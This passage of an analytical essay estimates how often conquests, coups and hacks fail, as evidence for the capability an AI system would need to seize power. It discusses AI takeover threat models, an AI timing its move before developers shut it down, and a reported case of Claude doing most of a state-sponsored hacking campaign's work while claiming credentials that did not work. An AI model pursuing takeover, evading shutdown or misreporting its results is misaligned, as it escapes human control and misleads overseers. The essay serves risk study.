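Several of the men who failed had already succeeded elsewhere, so we can compare different circumstances while holding capability roughly constant. Soto commanded horsemen under Pizarro when the Spaniards seized the Inca emperor. A few years later he took more than three times as many soldiers into North America, with the same kinds of weapons and much more experience, and died there having gained nothing. Almagro was Pizarro's partner in Peru before he failed in Chile. Ponce de León had led the conquest of Puerto Rico, and Montejo had served under Cortés.

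These pairs are hard to explain only by what the conquerors brought with them, since they took horses, steel, cunning and practice to Florida as well as to Peru. Their opponents, however, differed. In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards found a capital, a single ruler and a working system of tribute. According to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), the Inca state directed the labor of what eventually became millions of people, who produced food, wool and gold and built its palaces and roads. A conqueror who captured the ruler could keep giving orders through him. Florida and Yucatán had nobody whose capture would have given the Spaniards control of the country, as Lukeš's remark about the Maya suggests.

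A large empire may have been an easier target than scattered small towns. Anyone who uses Pizarro as a benchmark for an AI system therefore has to ask whether the system's opponents resemble the Inca court or the villages of Florida, which they can't learn by comparing intelligence or weapons.

### Allies, and the myth of exceptional men

Historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) disputes the idea that a handful of exceptional men brought down empires. Restall says Cortés's celebrated moves, such as finding interpreters, recruiting native allies and seizing the local ruler, were standard practice that Spaniards had developed in the Caribbean and Panama. Cortés also brought 200 native Cubans with him to Mexico.

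Restall particularly emphasizes the role of allies. When the Inca ruler Manco besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards would probably have lost without their Andean supporters. Those supporters grew from fewer than 1,000 to over 4,000 during the siege, as two of Manco's brothers changed sides. Several recent historians go further and reject the question of how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires, because it leaves out most of the people who fought.

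Kokotajlo can accept much of this, since his model is about recruiting allies, and the standard practices support his view that the conquistadors won through experience. If the winners were not geniuses, matching them might not take genius either. But Restall's evidence changes what an AI system would have to match. The table's force column lists 500 men for Cortés, but the army that took Tenochtitlán was at least 160 times as large, because the Tlaxcalans and others had their own reasons to destroy the Aztec capital. An AI system with Cortés's cunning but no such allies would have matched only a small part of what won the war.

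### What happened outside the Americas

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states between about 1500 and the later eighteenth century. He argues that they expanded because disease devastated the Americas, strong land powers cared little about controlling the sea, and Europeans in Asia and Africa usually deferred to local rulers. When they did not defer, they often lost. A Portuguese expedition of the 1570s towards the gold mines of Mutapa, in southern Africa, failed because of fighting and disease. Koxinga drove the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662, the Mughals defeated the English East India Company in the 1680s, and Omani forces took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698.

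A list of European defeats is as selective as a list of European victories, so it cannot show how often Europeans lost. It does show that Europeans also tried to conquer large states outside Mexico and Peru.

Military historians who give more weight to technology dispute Sharman's account. Geoffrey Parker, whose work Sharman criticizes, argued that warships with heavy guns and a new type of artillery fortress let small European garrisons hold ports against much larger armies. Bret Devereaux describes Portuguese warships as almost unbeatable by any other ship in the Indian Ocean. He sees an even wider gap in the Americas, where horses, steel or disciplined infantry alone would probably have been enough, and where a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages.

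Kokotajlo's argument requires an advantage that was real but modest, because he wants to show that an AI system could win without god-like technology. Neither side fully supports this. On Devereaux's view, the conquistadors had a very large advantage, which a slightly superior AI system would not match. On Sharman's, the advantage was small, and allies, disease and favorable circumstances mostly explain the conquests. The failures in Florida and Yucatán count against the strongest form of Devereaux's view, since the defenders there had no more horses or steel than the Aztecs.

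### How much depended on disease

Readers criticized the post most for its treatment of disease. In a reply to the post, Matthew Barnett argued that Old World epidemics were the main reason Mexico and Peru fell. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro's conquest, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. He attributed this to Africans' resistance to the same diseases.

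Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque had no help from disease, and that a plague could not make up for the difference in numbers. If an epidemic cuts an empire's strength by 90%, a force that had faced odds of 10,000 to 1 still faces 1,000 to 1. Barnett thought this reduced a society to its number of soldiers, when a state that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command and may stop functioning. Kokotajlo later suggested that the losses by the time of the conquests were closer to half.

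For a while Kokotajlo qualified his conclusion with "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Before starting the first, a nineteenth-century account of both conquests, he wrote down a prediction, with 80% confidence, that he would come to believe Cortés had a better than 10% chance of winning without smallpox. Afterwards he put the chance at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%. His main reason was that Cortés had ruled Mexico through its captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived, and that the rebellion that followed might never have happened if the Spaniards had not massacred nobles at a festival.

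That reason depends on a disputed story. Restall argues in his later book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that the emperor's early surrender was largely an invention that suited Cortés, who needed to justify an expedition he had no authority to make. If Cortés was closer to a guest in Tenochtitlán than its ruler, he had achieved much less before the smallpox epidemic than Kokotajlo supposed. The upper end of the estimate is therefore hard to defend, but the lower end still looks reasonable because the Tlaxcalan alliance also came before the epidemic.

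The failed expeditions also provide a little evidence about the role of disease. Epidemics had probably reached Yucatán by the early 1520s, and Montejo still failed twice to conquer it. Disease may have been necessary for the speed of the conquests in Mexico and Peru, but it was not enough to guarantee that a Spanish expedition would succeed.

### What survives of the argument

Failed expeditions don't refute Kokotajlo's claim that such conquest is "occasionally possible", because the successes are enough to support it. The description of the winners needs some correction, since the small force that conquered Mexico did so with a huge coalition it had gathered, but Kokotajlo's own model allows for this.

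The record suggests a few dozen sizable expeditions, of which a substantial minority gained something lasting. This supports a claim about likelihood better than a skeptic might expect; two successes in hundreds of comparable attempts would have made the conquests look like luck. But some of the successes were only single ports or small kingdoms, and the rate combines Pizarro's 1532 expedition, when he had a divided enemy and Cortés's advice, with his 1524 expedition, when he had neither. An analyst who claims that an AI system would *probably* succeed has to argue, on grounds other than the base rate, that its situation resembles Pizarro's in 1532.

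The table provides almost no basis for setting a capability threshold. The winning forces in the Americas started with between 168 and somewhat more than 500 men, and the losing ones with between 80 and 600, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. Pizarro's 168 men were the smallest force that won, which makes them the most striking benchmark, but the weakest winner on any long list is also likely to be one of the luckiest. The overlap doesn't show that numbers didn't matter, because the larger forces often went to places that were harder to conquer. Separating the effect of numbers from that of difficulty would require scoring each opponent's strength and unity as well as each expedition, and the opponents' scores would be largely guesswork for towns that left no written records of their own.

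## How often do coup attempts fail, and which attempts are counted?

A list of failed conquests has to be compiled from chronicles, one expedition at a time, but political scientists have already done most of this work for coups. Several teams have published lists of coup attempts since the Second World War that include the failures, so researchers can measure how misleading a list of only successful coups would be.

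### The standard count

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, some of which recorded only successful coups. They compared the resulting 2,141 potential events, many of them duplicates, with each other and with news reports. They kept those in which soldiers or other elites inside the state made an illegal and open attempt to remove the country's chief executive. Their dataset counts an attempt as successful if the plotters take power and hold it for at least seven days.

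"Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010" (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227, just under 50%, succeeded. A book about only the successful coups would leave out about one failure for every success. In the invented pool of 400 groups, the historian left out 18 failures for every success.

The rate has hardly changed since. Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, found that 245 of the 491 attempts in the updated data succeeded. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow within weeks, so these totals may soon change.

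Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day rule is somewhat arbitrary. It counts the Soviet coup of August 1991 as a failure because the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Some researchers instead define success as installing the government the plotters wanted, but outsiders rarely know what that was. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) uses a ten-day rule and reports nearly the same result, with 229 successes in 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 (48%). Both rules are lenient compared with the table of Iberian expeditions, where success required ten years of control. A lower rate is therefore appropriate for estimating the chance of a lasting seizure of power.

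The failure rate also depends on who counts as a coup plotter. Powell and Thyne include civilian members of the government because coups often begin with civilians, and the army decides later whether to join. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he couldn't win over enough of the military. A dataset limited to military plotters would exclude his attempt and would tend to exclude other failures of the same kind.

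Averages over many decades hide large changes in how often coups succeed. The Wilson Quarterly's *King Coup* reports Patrick McGowan's figures for Africa, where 26 of 54 attempts succeeded in the 12 years before 1990 (48%) but only 13 of 50 in the next 12 years (26%). Worldwide, Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded (67%). By choosing the region and period, an analyst could defend almost any success rate between a quarter and two-thirds.

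### Plots that never became open attempts

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt only if the plotters made a visible move. They discarded 167 events from the earlier datasets, mostly plots and rumors, because nobody had openly challenged the government. In October 2000, for instance, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody can tell whether the officers would have carried it out.

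The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from attempted coups. Version 2.2.2 covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups that failed and 281 conspiracies. An analyst can therefore calculate the failure rate with or without the conspiracies.

| Attempt pool | Attempts | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
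| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| The same, with the 167 discarded events added as failures | 624 | 227 | 36% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

In both datasets, adding the known plots lowers the success rate by 13 or 14 percentage points. The 54% rate applies to an actor who is ready to move openly, while the 41% rate is closer to the chances of one who still has to recruit accomplices and avoid discovery.

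Even 41% is probably too high for that earlier stage. The Cline Center describes its third category as thwarted conspiracies, so it includes only plots that someone discovered. If as many plots as it contains went unrecorded, the rate would fall to 33%, and the data don't show how many there were.

Failures can also be overcounted. Governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests or emergency powers, so some of the 281 conspiracies may never have existed. This is one of Powell and Thyne's reasons for leaving plots out.

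Additions to the Cline Center's dataset show that researchers tend to miss plots and attempts that didn't succeed. An earlier version, which ran to the end of 2023, had 443 realized coups, 352 attempted coups and 205 conspiracies. The total has since grown by 161, and only 29 of the additions are successes. Few of the other 132 are recent events. According to the Cline Center, 66 of the 161 came from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from another research team's dataset. Discarded events are especially likely to be plots, so the additions aren't a fair sample of everything still missing. But they lowered the success rate, counting conspiracies as attempts, from 44% to 41% in about two years.

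Powell and Thyne tested their data for this problem. More than three-quarters of the sources they list are from the New York Times, so they checked whether the events they couldn't verify came mainly from places that Western newspapers covered poorly. Regional differences fit that pattern but were not statistically significant. The test is only mildly reassuring, because it used events that an earlier researcher had already heard of and so could not detect failed attempts that nobody wrote down.

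### People with no position in the state

The definition of a coup also excludes attempts to seize a state from outside it. Powell and Thyne discarded 153 events in which rebels or insurgents did the fighting, and 18 carried out by foreign governments or mercenaries. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of coups, but an AI system that holds no office and commands no troops is more like these outsiders than like a general. The 50% rate is almost no evidence of how often outsiders succeed.

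Some failed coup attempts are well documented. In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, set out with a group of mercenaries to replace the president of Equatorial Guinea with an exiled politician. Police in Zimbabwe arrested him and about 70 others when they stopped at Harare airport to collect weapons, and the main force never reached Equatorial Guinea. In May 2020 about 60 men, mostly deserters from the Venezuelan security forces, tried to land by boat from Colombia and capture President Nicolás Maduro. Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier, helped organize them. The Associated Press had published details of the plan two days before the attempted landing. Venezuelan forces killed several of the men and soon captured most of the rest.

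Outsiders do sometimes succeed. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a small country in the Indian Ocean, with about 50 men armed with rifles and overthrew the president. That would make him a striking benchmark actor. But the year before, he had landed in Benin with about 90 men and fled within hours, and a list of successful coups would leave that attempt out.

Three famous failures and one success don't establish a base rate, because these are the cases that journalists wrote books and long articles about. An analyst would need to count outsider attempts the way Powell and Thyne counted coups. The Cline Center partly does this by including coups by rebels, but its overall rate mixes them with coups by generals and ministers.

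### Success by rank

Rank also matters a great deal among insiders. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied 471 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 (51%) succeeded. He grouped the attempts by the plotters' rank: usually generals at the top, majors and colonels who command fighting units in the middle, and captains, lieutenants and enlisted soldiers at the bottom. According to the summary of his results in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank.

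Singh explains this by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others do. Officers don't want to fight their own army or end up on the losing side, so they try to guess which side their colleagues will join. Generals can use their connections and authority to persuade everyone that the outcome is already decided. Junior officers lack both, so they have to create that belief in other ways, often by seizing a radio station.

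Orbach describes a Japanese attempt that fits the theory, though it predates Singh's data. In February 1936 a group of mostly lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the area. They then became almost paralyzed whenever they met senior officers. Their allies among the generals abandoned them once the coup had stalled and the emperor had ordered the army to crush it.

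Albrecht and colleagues report success rates for a similar division. They separate elite officers, who already belong to the political leadership as defense ministers, chiefs of staff or members of a ruling junta, from combat officers, who don't. The numbers of successes below are calculated from their totals and percentages.

| Plotters, 1950–2017 | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
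| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

The overall rate of 48% is not close to the rate for either group. The same person can also lead coups in both groups. Albrecht and colleagues class Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as a combat officer coup and his 1954 coup as an elite one. He was a colonel both times, but the second counts as elite because he sat on the junta by then.

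*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites Chile in 1973 as a precedent, and the case shows how much the choice of which attempts to count matters for a benchmark. In June, Lieutenant Colonel Roberto Souper led a tank regiment against the presidential palace. The army's commander, Carlos Prats, stayed loyal to President Salvador Allende, and the revolt collapsed within hours. In September, Augusto Pinochet, by then commander-in-chief of the army, overthrew Allende together with the leaders of the other services. Accounts of the September coup often leave Souper out, but an AI system that had gained control of one military unit would be in his position rather than Pinochet's.

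The gap between 76% and 29% may overstate the effect of position. A general who secretly backed a failed coup has reason to deny it, which leaves the blame on the junior officers who openly took part. Senior officers may also be better at judging when to act. High rank doesn't guarantee success, either. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that the 1991 Soviet coup failed even though all the high-level officers supported it.

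### Plotters choose when to move

All these rates come from attempts made at moments the plotters chose. Zhu compares the 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) since 1950. That is roughly one attempt for every 25 country-years, yet about half of the attempts succeeded. He concludes that plotters are highly selective. Failure can mean prison, exile or death, so they wait until their chances look good.

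Suppose a colonel's coup attempt would have a 5% chance of success in nine years out of ten and a 60% chance in the tenth, when the president is ill and the army is unpaid. If every such colonel waits for the tenth year, a dataset of attempts will show a 60% success rate. Someone who had to act in a randomly chosen year would have a 10.5% chance.

Some evidence suggests that plotters do behave like this. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center of research on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, plotters facing rulers who had taken measures against coups moved either just after a change of power or when the ruler had stayed so long that he had become a lame duck. Attempts are also concentrated in certain countries. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports Singh's finding that armies that have carried out a successful coup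 are more likely to try again. It adds that 22 of the 29 coups and attempts in the first half of the 2010s took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development ranking. Powell and Thyne found only 12 attempts in Europe in six decades, four of them successful. The 50% rate comes mostly from poor countries with a history of coups, so it is a weak guide to what would happen in a rich and stable one.

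The 4% figure shows that attempts are rare but not why, so we can't use it to work out how much lower the success rate would be at a random moment. If attempts would have failed in every country-year that had none, the rate would be about 2%, or 245 successes in 12,000. But in many of those years nobody with soldiers wanted to remove the government, and some of those governments might have fallen easily.

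Zhu goes further and proposes that plotters need at least a 50% chance before they act. He reasons from the expected payoff. If success is worth B to the plotter, failure costs him C and his chance of success is p, he should move when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Since nobody can measure B or C, Zhu treats them as roughly equal, which makes the cutoff 50%. He thinks the observed success rate of 49.9% somewhat supports this. But if all plotters judged their chances correctly and none attempted a coup with less than a 50% chance of success, the average rate would be well above 50%, so the observed rate fits the cutoff less well than it seems to.

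The combat officers, who succeeded in 29% of their 286 attempts, fit even worse. If they judged their odds correctly, the gain from success must have been about two and a half times the loss from failure. Some were probably overconfident, and others were afraid of what would happen if they did nothing. Zhu mentions Idi Amin, who overthrew Uganda's president in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from his command. Selection raises the success rate, but many people still attempt coups when the odds are against them.

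The success rate of coup attempts whose plotters chose when to act is the right benchmark for an actor that can wait for a good opportunity, as an AI system might. That rate is too high for an actor that has to act by a deadline, such as before its developers shut it down.

### How much the failures change the estimate

A reader who knew only about the 229 successful military coups would miss 45 failed attempts by elite officers and 203 by combat officers. Elite officers succeeded about three times for every failure, so their successes are a fair guide to what someone in their position can do. Combat officers failed about five times for every two successes, so a reader who took the successes as typical would overestimate their chances by a factor of more than three.

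An AI system that runs a government's communications and can issue orders in its leaders' names has some of the advantages that made generals successful, while one that can only send messages from outside the government has almost none.

None of these rates is a point on a success curve, because generals and lieutenants chose different moments and faced different governments. The rates are still precise enough for some decisions, since a developer who would take precautions against a 1% chance of a seizure of power would also take them at 29% or 76%. The lack of a count for outsiders matters more to that developer, because outsiders' chance of success could be above or below 1%.

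## What do lists of successful hacks leave out?

Political scientists can count coup attempts because each one has a date and a target and openly challenges the ruler. Hacking attempts have no agreed definition. One attempt might be a single fraudulent email, a break-in at one company, or a campaign that runs for months against dozens of organizations. Without a standard set of attempts, nobody can calculate a base rate of success for hacking in general.

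Interviews for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), show how much attempts can differ. One large business blocks more than 1,000 phishing attempts, or messages meant to trick its staff, every week. At another, criminals researched one employee for 12 months before a phone scam that nearly got them half a million pounds. If the scam and each phishing message are all counted as single attempts, the base rate will almost entirely reflect the messages.

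People who compile datasets have to choose what unit to count. GoTech's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026), from a research center at the University of Maryland, counts either a single unauthorized effort or the culmination of many as one event. The choice of unit can reverse a trend. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) found that the number of operations against organizations in the European Union had fallen slightly, while the number of targets affected had risen.

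### One campaign, three success rates

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic discovered that a group was using its model Claude to break into organizations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

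Few accounts of hacking campaigns give both the number of targets and the number of successes. An analyst who has both can calculate a success rate, but the rate depends on the unit counted. In the table, "a handful" means between three and six.

| Unit of attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request to Claude | Thousands | 3–6 | Under 1% |
| One target organization | About 30 | 3–6 | 10–20% |
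| The whole campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Counting requests is the least useful, because most were small steps that could not have produced a break-in by themselves. The other two rates are both informative, and they are compatible because a group that usually fails against any given organization can still be nearly certain to get in somewhere. For example, a group with an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 organizations has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one. That is good enough for a spy who would accept any of the 30, but a saboteur who needs one particular power company still has only a 10% chance. Real campaigns are less predictable than this calculation suggests, since a group that uses the same tools everywhere may succeed or fail everywhere at once.

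The 10–20% figure could be too low or too high. Anthropic counted only confirmed intrusions, and it banned the group's accounts over ten days as it found them. It may therefore have missed intrusions at some of the other 25 or so targets, or the bans may have cut attacks on them short. Anthropic also doesn't say how far the group had to get with an organization before counting it as a target. If some targets were added only after the group had found a weakness, the rate would be too high for an attacker starting from nothing.

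People still made the main decisions, choosing the targets, approving the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure effort, so they don't show how the campaign would have gone without the operators' judgment. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so someone had to check its results.

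Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups with fewer resources can now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. This has some support, since the attackers relied mostly on freely available tools. But the benchmark is a well-funded, professionally coordinated team that also had Claude, so its success is evidence of uplift for teams like that. To learn what weaker groups could do with the same model, an analyst would need to know how often they had tried, which Anthropic's report on this campaign doesn't cover.

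Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized Anthropic for publishing no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Anthropic also named none of the victims, so outsiders can't check the number of targets or intrusions, or the estimate of how much Claude did alone. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it promotes Claude for cyber defense. This gives little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, and a company exaggerating its product's power would be unlikely to volunteer that most of the attempted intrusions failed or that Claude made things up. The 80–90% estimate deserves more doubt than the claim that a few intrusions succeeded.

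We can learn very little from the campaign's own 100% success rate. Anthropic wrote about GTG-1002 because it considered the case the first of its kind, and it would have been less likely to report on a group that had used Claude against 30 organizations and got into none.

### Blocked attempts and undetected intrusions

Unlike successful coups, which quickly become public, many successful intrusions are never discovered, because a spy who steals documents usually doesn't want the victim to notice. Records of hacking therefore omit successes as well as failures, and the two omissions distort the apparent success rate in opposite directions.

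Suppose attackers try to break into 1,000 organizations. Defenders block 900 of the attempts and 100 succeed, so the true success rate is 10%. The victims discover and report 60 of the successes, while the other 40 go undetected. Organizations rarely announce that they have blocked an attack, so only 20 of the 900 failures become public. Someone who relies on public reports will see 60 successes in 80 attempts, a rate of 75%. Someone who could read every organization's security logs would see all 900 failures but still only 60 successes, a rate of about 6%.

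The size of the error depends on how much more likely a success is to be recorded than a failure. If d is the share of successes that someone records and b is the share of failures, then

observed odds of success = true odds of success × d/b

In the public reports, d is 60% and b is about 2.2%, so the odds look 27 times as good as they are. In the security logs, d is still 60% but b is 100%, so the odds look 0.6 times as good as they are. The errors would cancel out if d and b were equal, but nobody can assume that without separate evidence about what went unreported.

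Hidden successes also affect the success curve, because skilled intruders are probably better at staying hidden. A list of known hackers will therefore tend to leave out some of the most capable. The 2020 breach of the software company SolarWinds, which the US government attributed to Russian operatives, affected thousands of the company's customers but stayed secret for most of that year. A researcher listing major intrusions that summer would have left it out. The famous hackers either wanted attention, needed it because they were demanding a ransom, or were caught.

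An analyst who wants to know how little skill a successful hack takes may not mind missing the most skilled intruders. Blocked attempts matter more for that purpose, because most people who tried with little skill were presumably blocked.

### What the main records count

The largest public databases leave out failed attempts on purpose. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, 2026) describes a collection of 16,382 events in 175 countries since 2014. Researchers add an event only if it had a discernible effect on an identifiable victim, and they exclude unsuccessful intrusions, so the database's success rate is 100% by definition. It is still valuable for studying who attacks whom.

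Harry and colleagues reviewed 13 other datasets, some of which are even more selective. The widely used timeline from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concentrates on attacks on governments and defense companies and on incidents that cost more than $1 million. An analyst who picks benchmark actors from that list is choosing from the largest successes.

Where researchers look also affects what they find. After the Maryland team began monitoring news in more than 65 languages in January 2025, the American share of recorded events dropped from 48.8% to 36.9%. Harry and colleagues think this probably reflects better coverage of other countries more than a real change in who was attacked. If so, the earlier list had missed many successful hacks because they happened in other countries.

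Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on data from nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. It covers more than 31,000 incidents between October 2024 and November 2025, of which more than 22,000, or 71%, were confirmed data breaches. Verizon defines an incident as an event that has already compromised a system or its data, so the report leaves out attacks that the victim's defenses stopped. The 71% is therefore not the success rate of attempted attacks.

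The same mistake makes comparisons between industries misleading. In education, 1,252 of 1,302 incidents were breaches (96%), while in finance 1,300 of 3,809 were (34%). Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone obtained data, which usually doesn't happen when an attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Many of the other incidents at banks may therefore have achieved what the attackers wanted, so the figures don't show that banks stop two-thirds of attacks while schools stop almost none.

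An attacker can also breach a system without getting what they wanted. Ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, was involved in 48% of the breaches, but 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay. The attacks on those victims count as successes only if success means getting into the system rather than getting paid.

Datasets on political and state hacking have a similar gap. EuRepoC (2023) includes a foiled operation only if the attackers got inside the network. It therefore omits attackers who tried for a year and never got in, even though it includes those who got in and then did nothing. The repository has grown quickly, and by August 2026 EuRepoC's *The Cyber Threat Landscape* gave a total of 4,817 incidents, but adding more incidents of the same kind doesn't add the missing failures.

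The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset covers hacking between rival states. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, version 2.0 has 433 publicly attributed incidents from 2000 to 2020, and one incident can contain many separate attacks. Its compilers also recorded whether the target state made a concession. Targets did so in 2.8% of incidents, compared with 4.5% of the 266 in the previous version. Both percentages equal about 12 concessions, so the 167 additional incidents seem to have added none. As with the additions to the Cline Center's list of coups, a longer list made success look rarer, although some of the new incidents came from later years rather than a better search.

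The 2.8% figure is the share of incidents that produced a concession, not the success rate of state hackers. Espionage made up 61% of the incidents, and spies want information, not concessions. If all 12 concessions came from the other 39%, the rate for those incidents would be about 7%. The spies may have succeeded nearly every time, at least among the cases that someone discovered and traced to a government.

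### Surveys that count attempts

Victim surveys come closer to counting all attempts because they can ask about attacks that failed. The British survey covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and included attacks that didn't get past an organization's defenses. It found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Of those, 19% (about 8% of all businesses) had suffered a negative outcome, such as stolen money or temporary loss of access to files. DSIT interprets the 19% as a sign that a large proportion of attacks fail.

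The conclusion is almost certainly right, but 19% is the share of affected businesses that suffered harm at least once in a year, not the share of attacks that caused harm. Of the affected businesses, 29% had a breach or attack at least weekly. A business attacked once a week and harmed once in the year would count towards the 19%, though only one attack in 52, or about 2%, had succeeded. For the company that blocks 1,000 phishing messages a week, one harmful message in a year would mean a success rate of about 0.002%.

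The survey can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Large businesses were more likely to report an attack than the smallest ones (69% against 42%), and DSIT suggests that small organizations may be worse at spotting them. Fewer than 0.5% of the affected businesses said they had lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property. This is the kind of theft that victims are most likely to miss, so the low figure may reflect poor detection as much as good defenses. DSIT adds in the survey's technical report that organizations that have suffered serious incidents may be less willing to take part.

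DSIT's separate estimate of cyber crime is not a count of successful attacks, because it includes phishing messages that addressed an organization or its staff by name, even if nobody responded. It does leave out attacks that software stopped, and it counts a chain of linked attacks as one crime. By this measure, 44% of the businesses that identified a breach or attack were victims of crime, more than twice the share that suffered a negative outcome.

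Phishing simulations avoid most of these problems. A company sends its staff harmless imitations of fraudulent messages and records every one, so it knows what share of people responded. Laboratory tests of AI agents also record every attempt. Verizon reports that the median success rate was 40% higher for phishing simulations by phone call or text message than for those by email. But a click is only an early step in a real attack, and the simulations don't show how often a criminal who gets a click goes on to steal anything.

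### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On 4 February 2016, hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 fraudulent payment requests in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. According to TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, the requests totalled $951 million, and the hackers had been inside the Bangladeshi bank's systems for months. In *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*, the US Department of Justice put the theft at $81 million and blamed a team sponsored by North Korea. Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* (2021) reports around $100 million, citing a later indictment. The $100 million figure probably includes a transfer of about $20 million to Sri Lanka, which the bank there returned.

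By most press accounts, luck saved much of the money. The hackers misspelled "foundation" in the name of the Sri Lankan recipient, and a bank passing on the payment asked about the misspelling. The New York Fed held back 30 other requests, reportedly because the address of a bank branch in Manila contained the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on an American sanctions list. Four payments reached the thieves' accounts in the Philippines.

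| What counts as success | Attempted | Achieved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the bank's systems | 1 bank | 1 bank | 100% |
| Getting a payment to the thieves | 35 requests | 4 payments | 11% |
| Getting the money | $951 million | $81 million | 9% |

If a dataset lists the theft as a success, readers may take it as proof that a hacking team can steal nearly a billion dollars from a central bank, when this team got $81 million. If an analyst codes it by the share obtained, the team seems to have mostly failed, even though $81 million is an enormous sum for a bank robbery. Analysts can avoid both problems by stating the size of the harm they are asking about before they look at the case. A study of what it takes to steal $50 million would count this theft as a success, but a study of what it takes to steal $500 million would not.

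The 9% is also the share of the requested money that the hackers got, not their chance of success. A team that always gets 9% of what it asks for and a team that has a 9% chance of getting everything would steal the same amount on average, but only the second could cost a bank $951 million. The Bangladesh case looks more like the second, because the New York Fed might have paid most of the requests if the branch address had been different. The outcome therefore doesn't show that the hackers had only a small chance of stealing $500 million. Near misses are counted as failures, even though they are some evidence that the actor was close to the capability required.

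The group's other attempts count against treating Bangladesh as typical. Radio Free Asia reports that the United States accused three North Koreans of trying to steal $1.3 billion from banks and cryptocurrency companies around the world, and the Bangladesh requests would account for nearly three-quarters of that. Investigators have linked the same hackers to several less famous attempts on banks. Tien Phong Bank in Vietnam stopped a transfer of more than €1 million in late 2015. Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan recovered nearly all of the $60 million that hackers sent abroad in 2017, and an attempt to take $110 million from the Mexican bank Bancomext failed in 2018. Of these four cases, Bangladesh is the only one in which the thieves kept a large sum. Four cases are too few for a reliable base rate, particularly as other banks may have blocked attempts or suffered losses without saying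 so, but they are enough to show that the hackers did much better in Bangladesh than they usually did.

The thieves also needed help outside the computer network. Accomplices had opened accounts in Manila months earlier, and others moved the money through casinos before the authorities could freeze it. An AI system with the hackers' technical skill but no accomplices might have broken into the bank and sent the same 35 requests without getting any money.

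## How should failed attempts enter an estimate of the capability needed?

To estimate a capability threshold, an analyst has to know how capable each actor was, including those who failed. The arithmetic is fairly easy. The main difficulties are deciding what counts as an attempt, rating actors whose outcomes are already known, and allowing for failures that left no record.

A workable procedure has seven steps:

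1. State the goal, and the starting point after which an effort counts as an attempt.
2. Gather cases by a rule that ignores how they ended.
3. Rate each actor's capability using only information from before the outcome.
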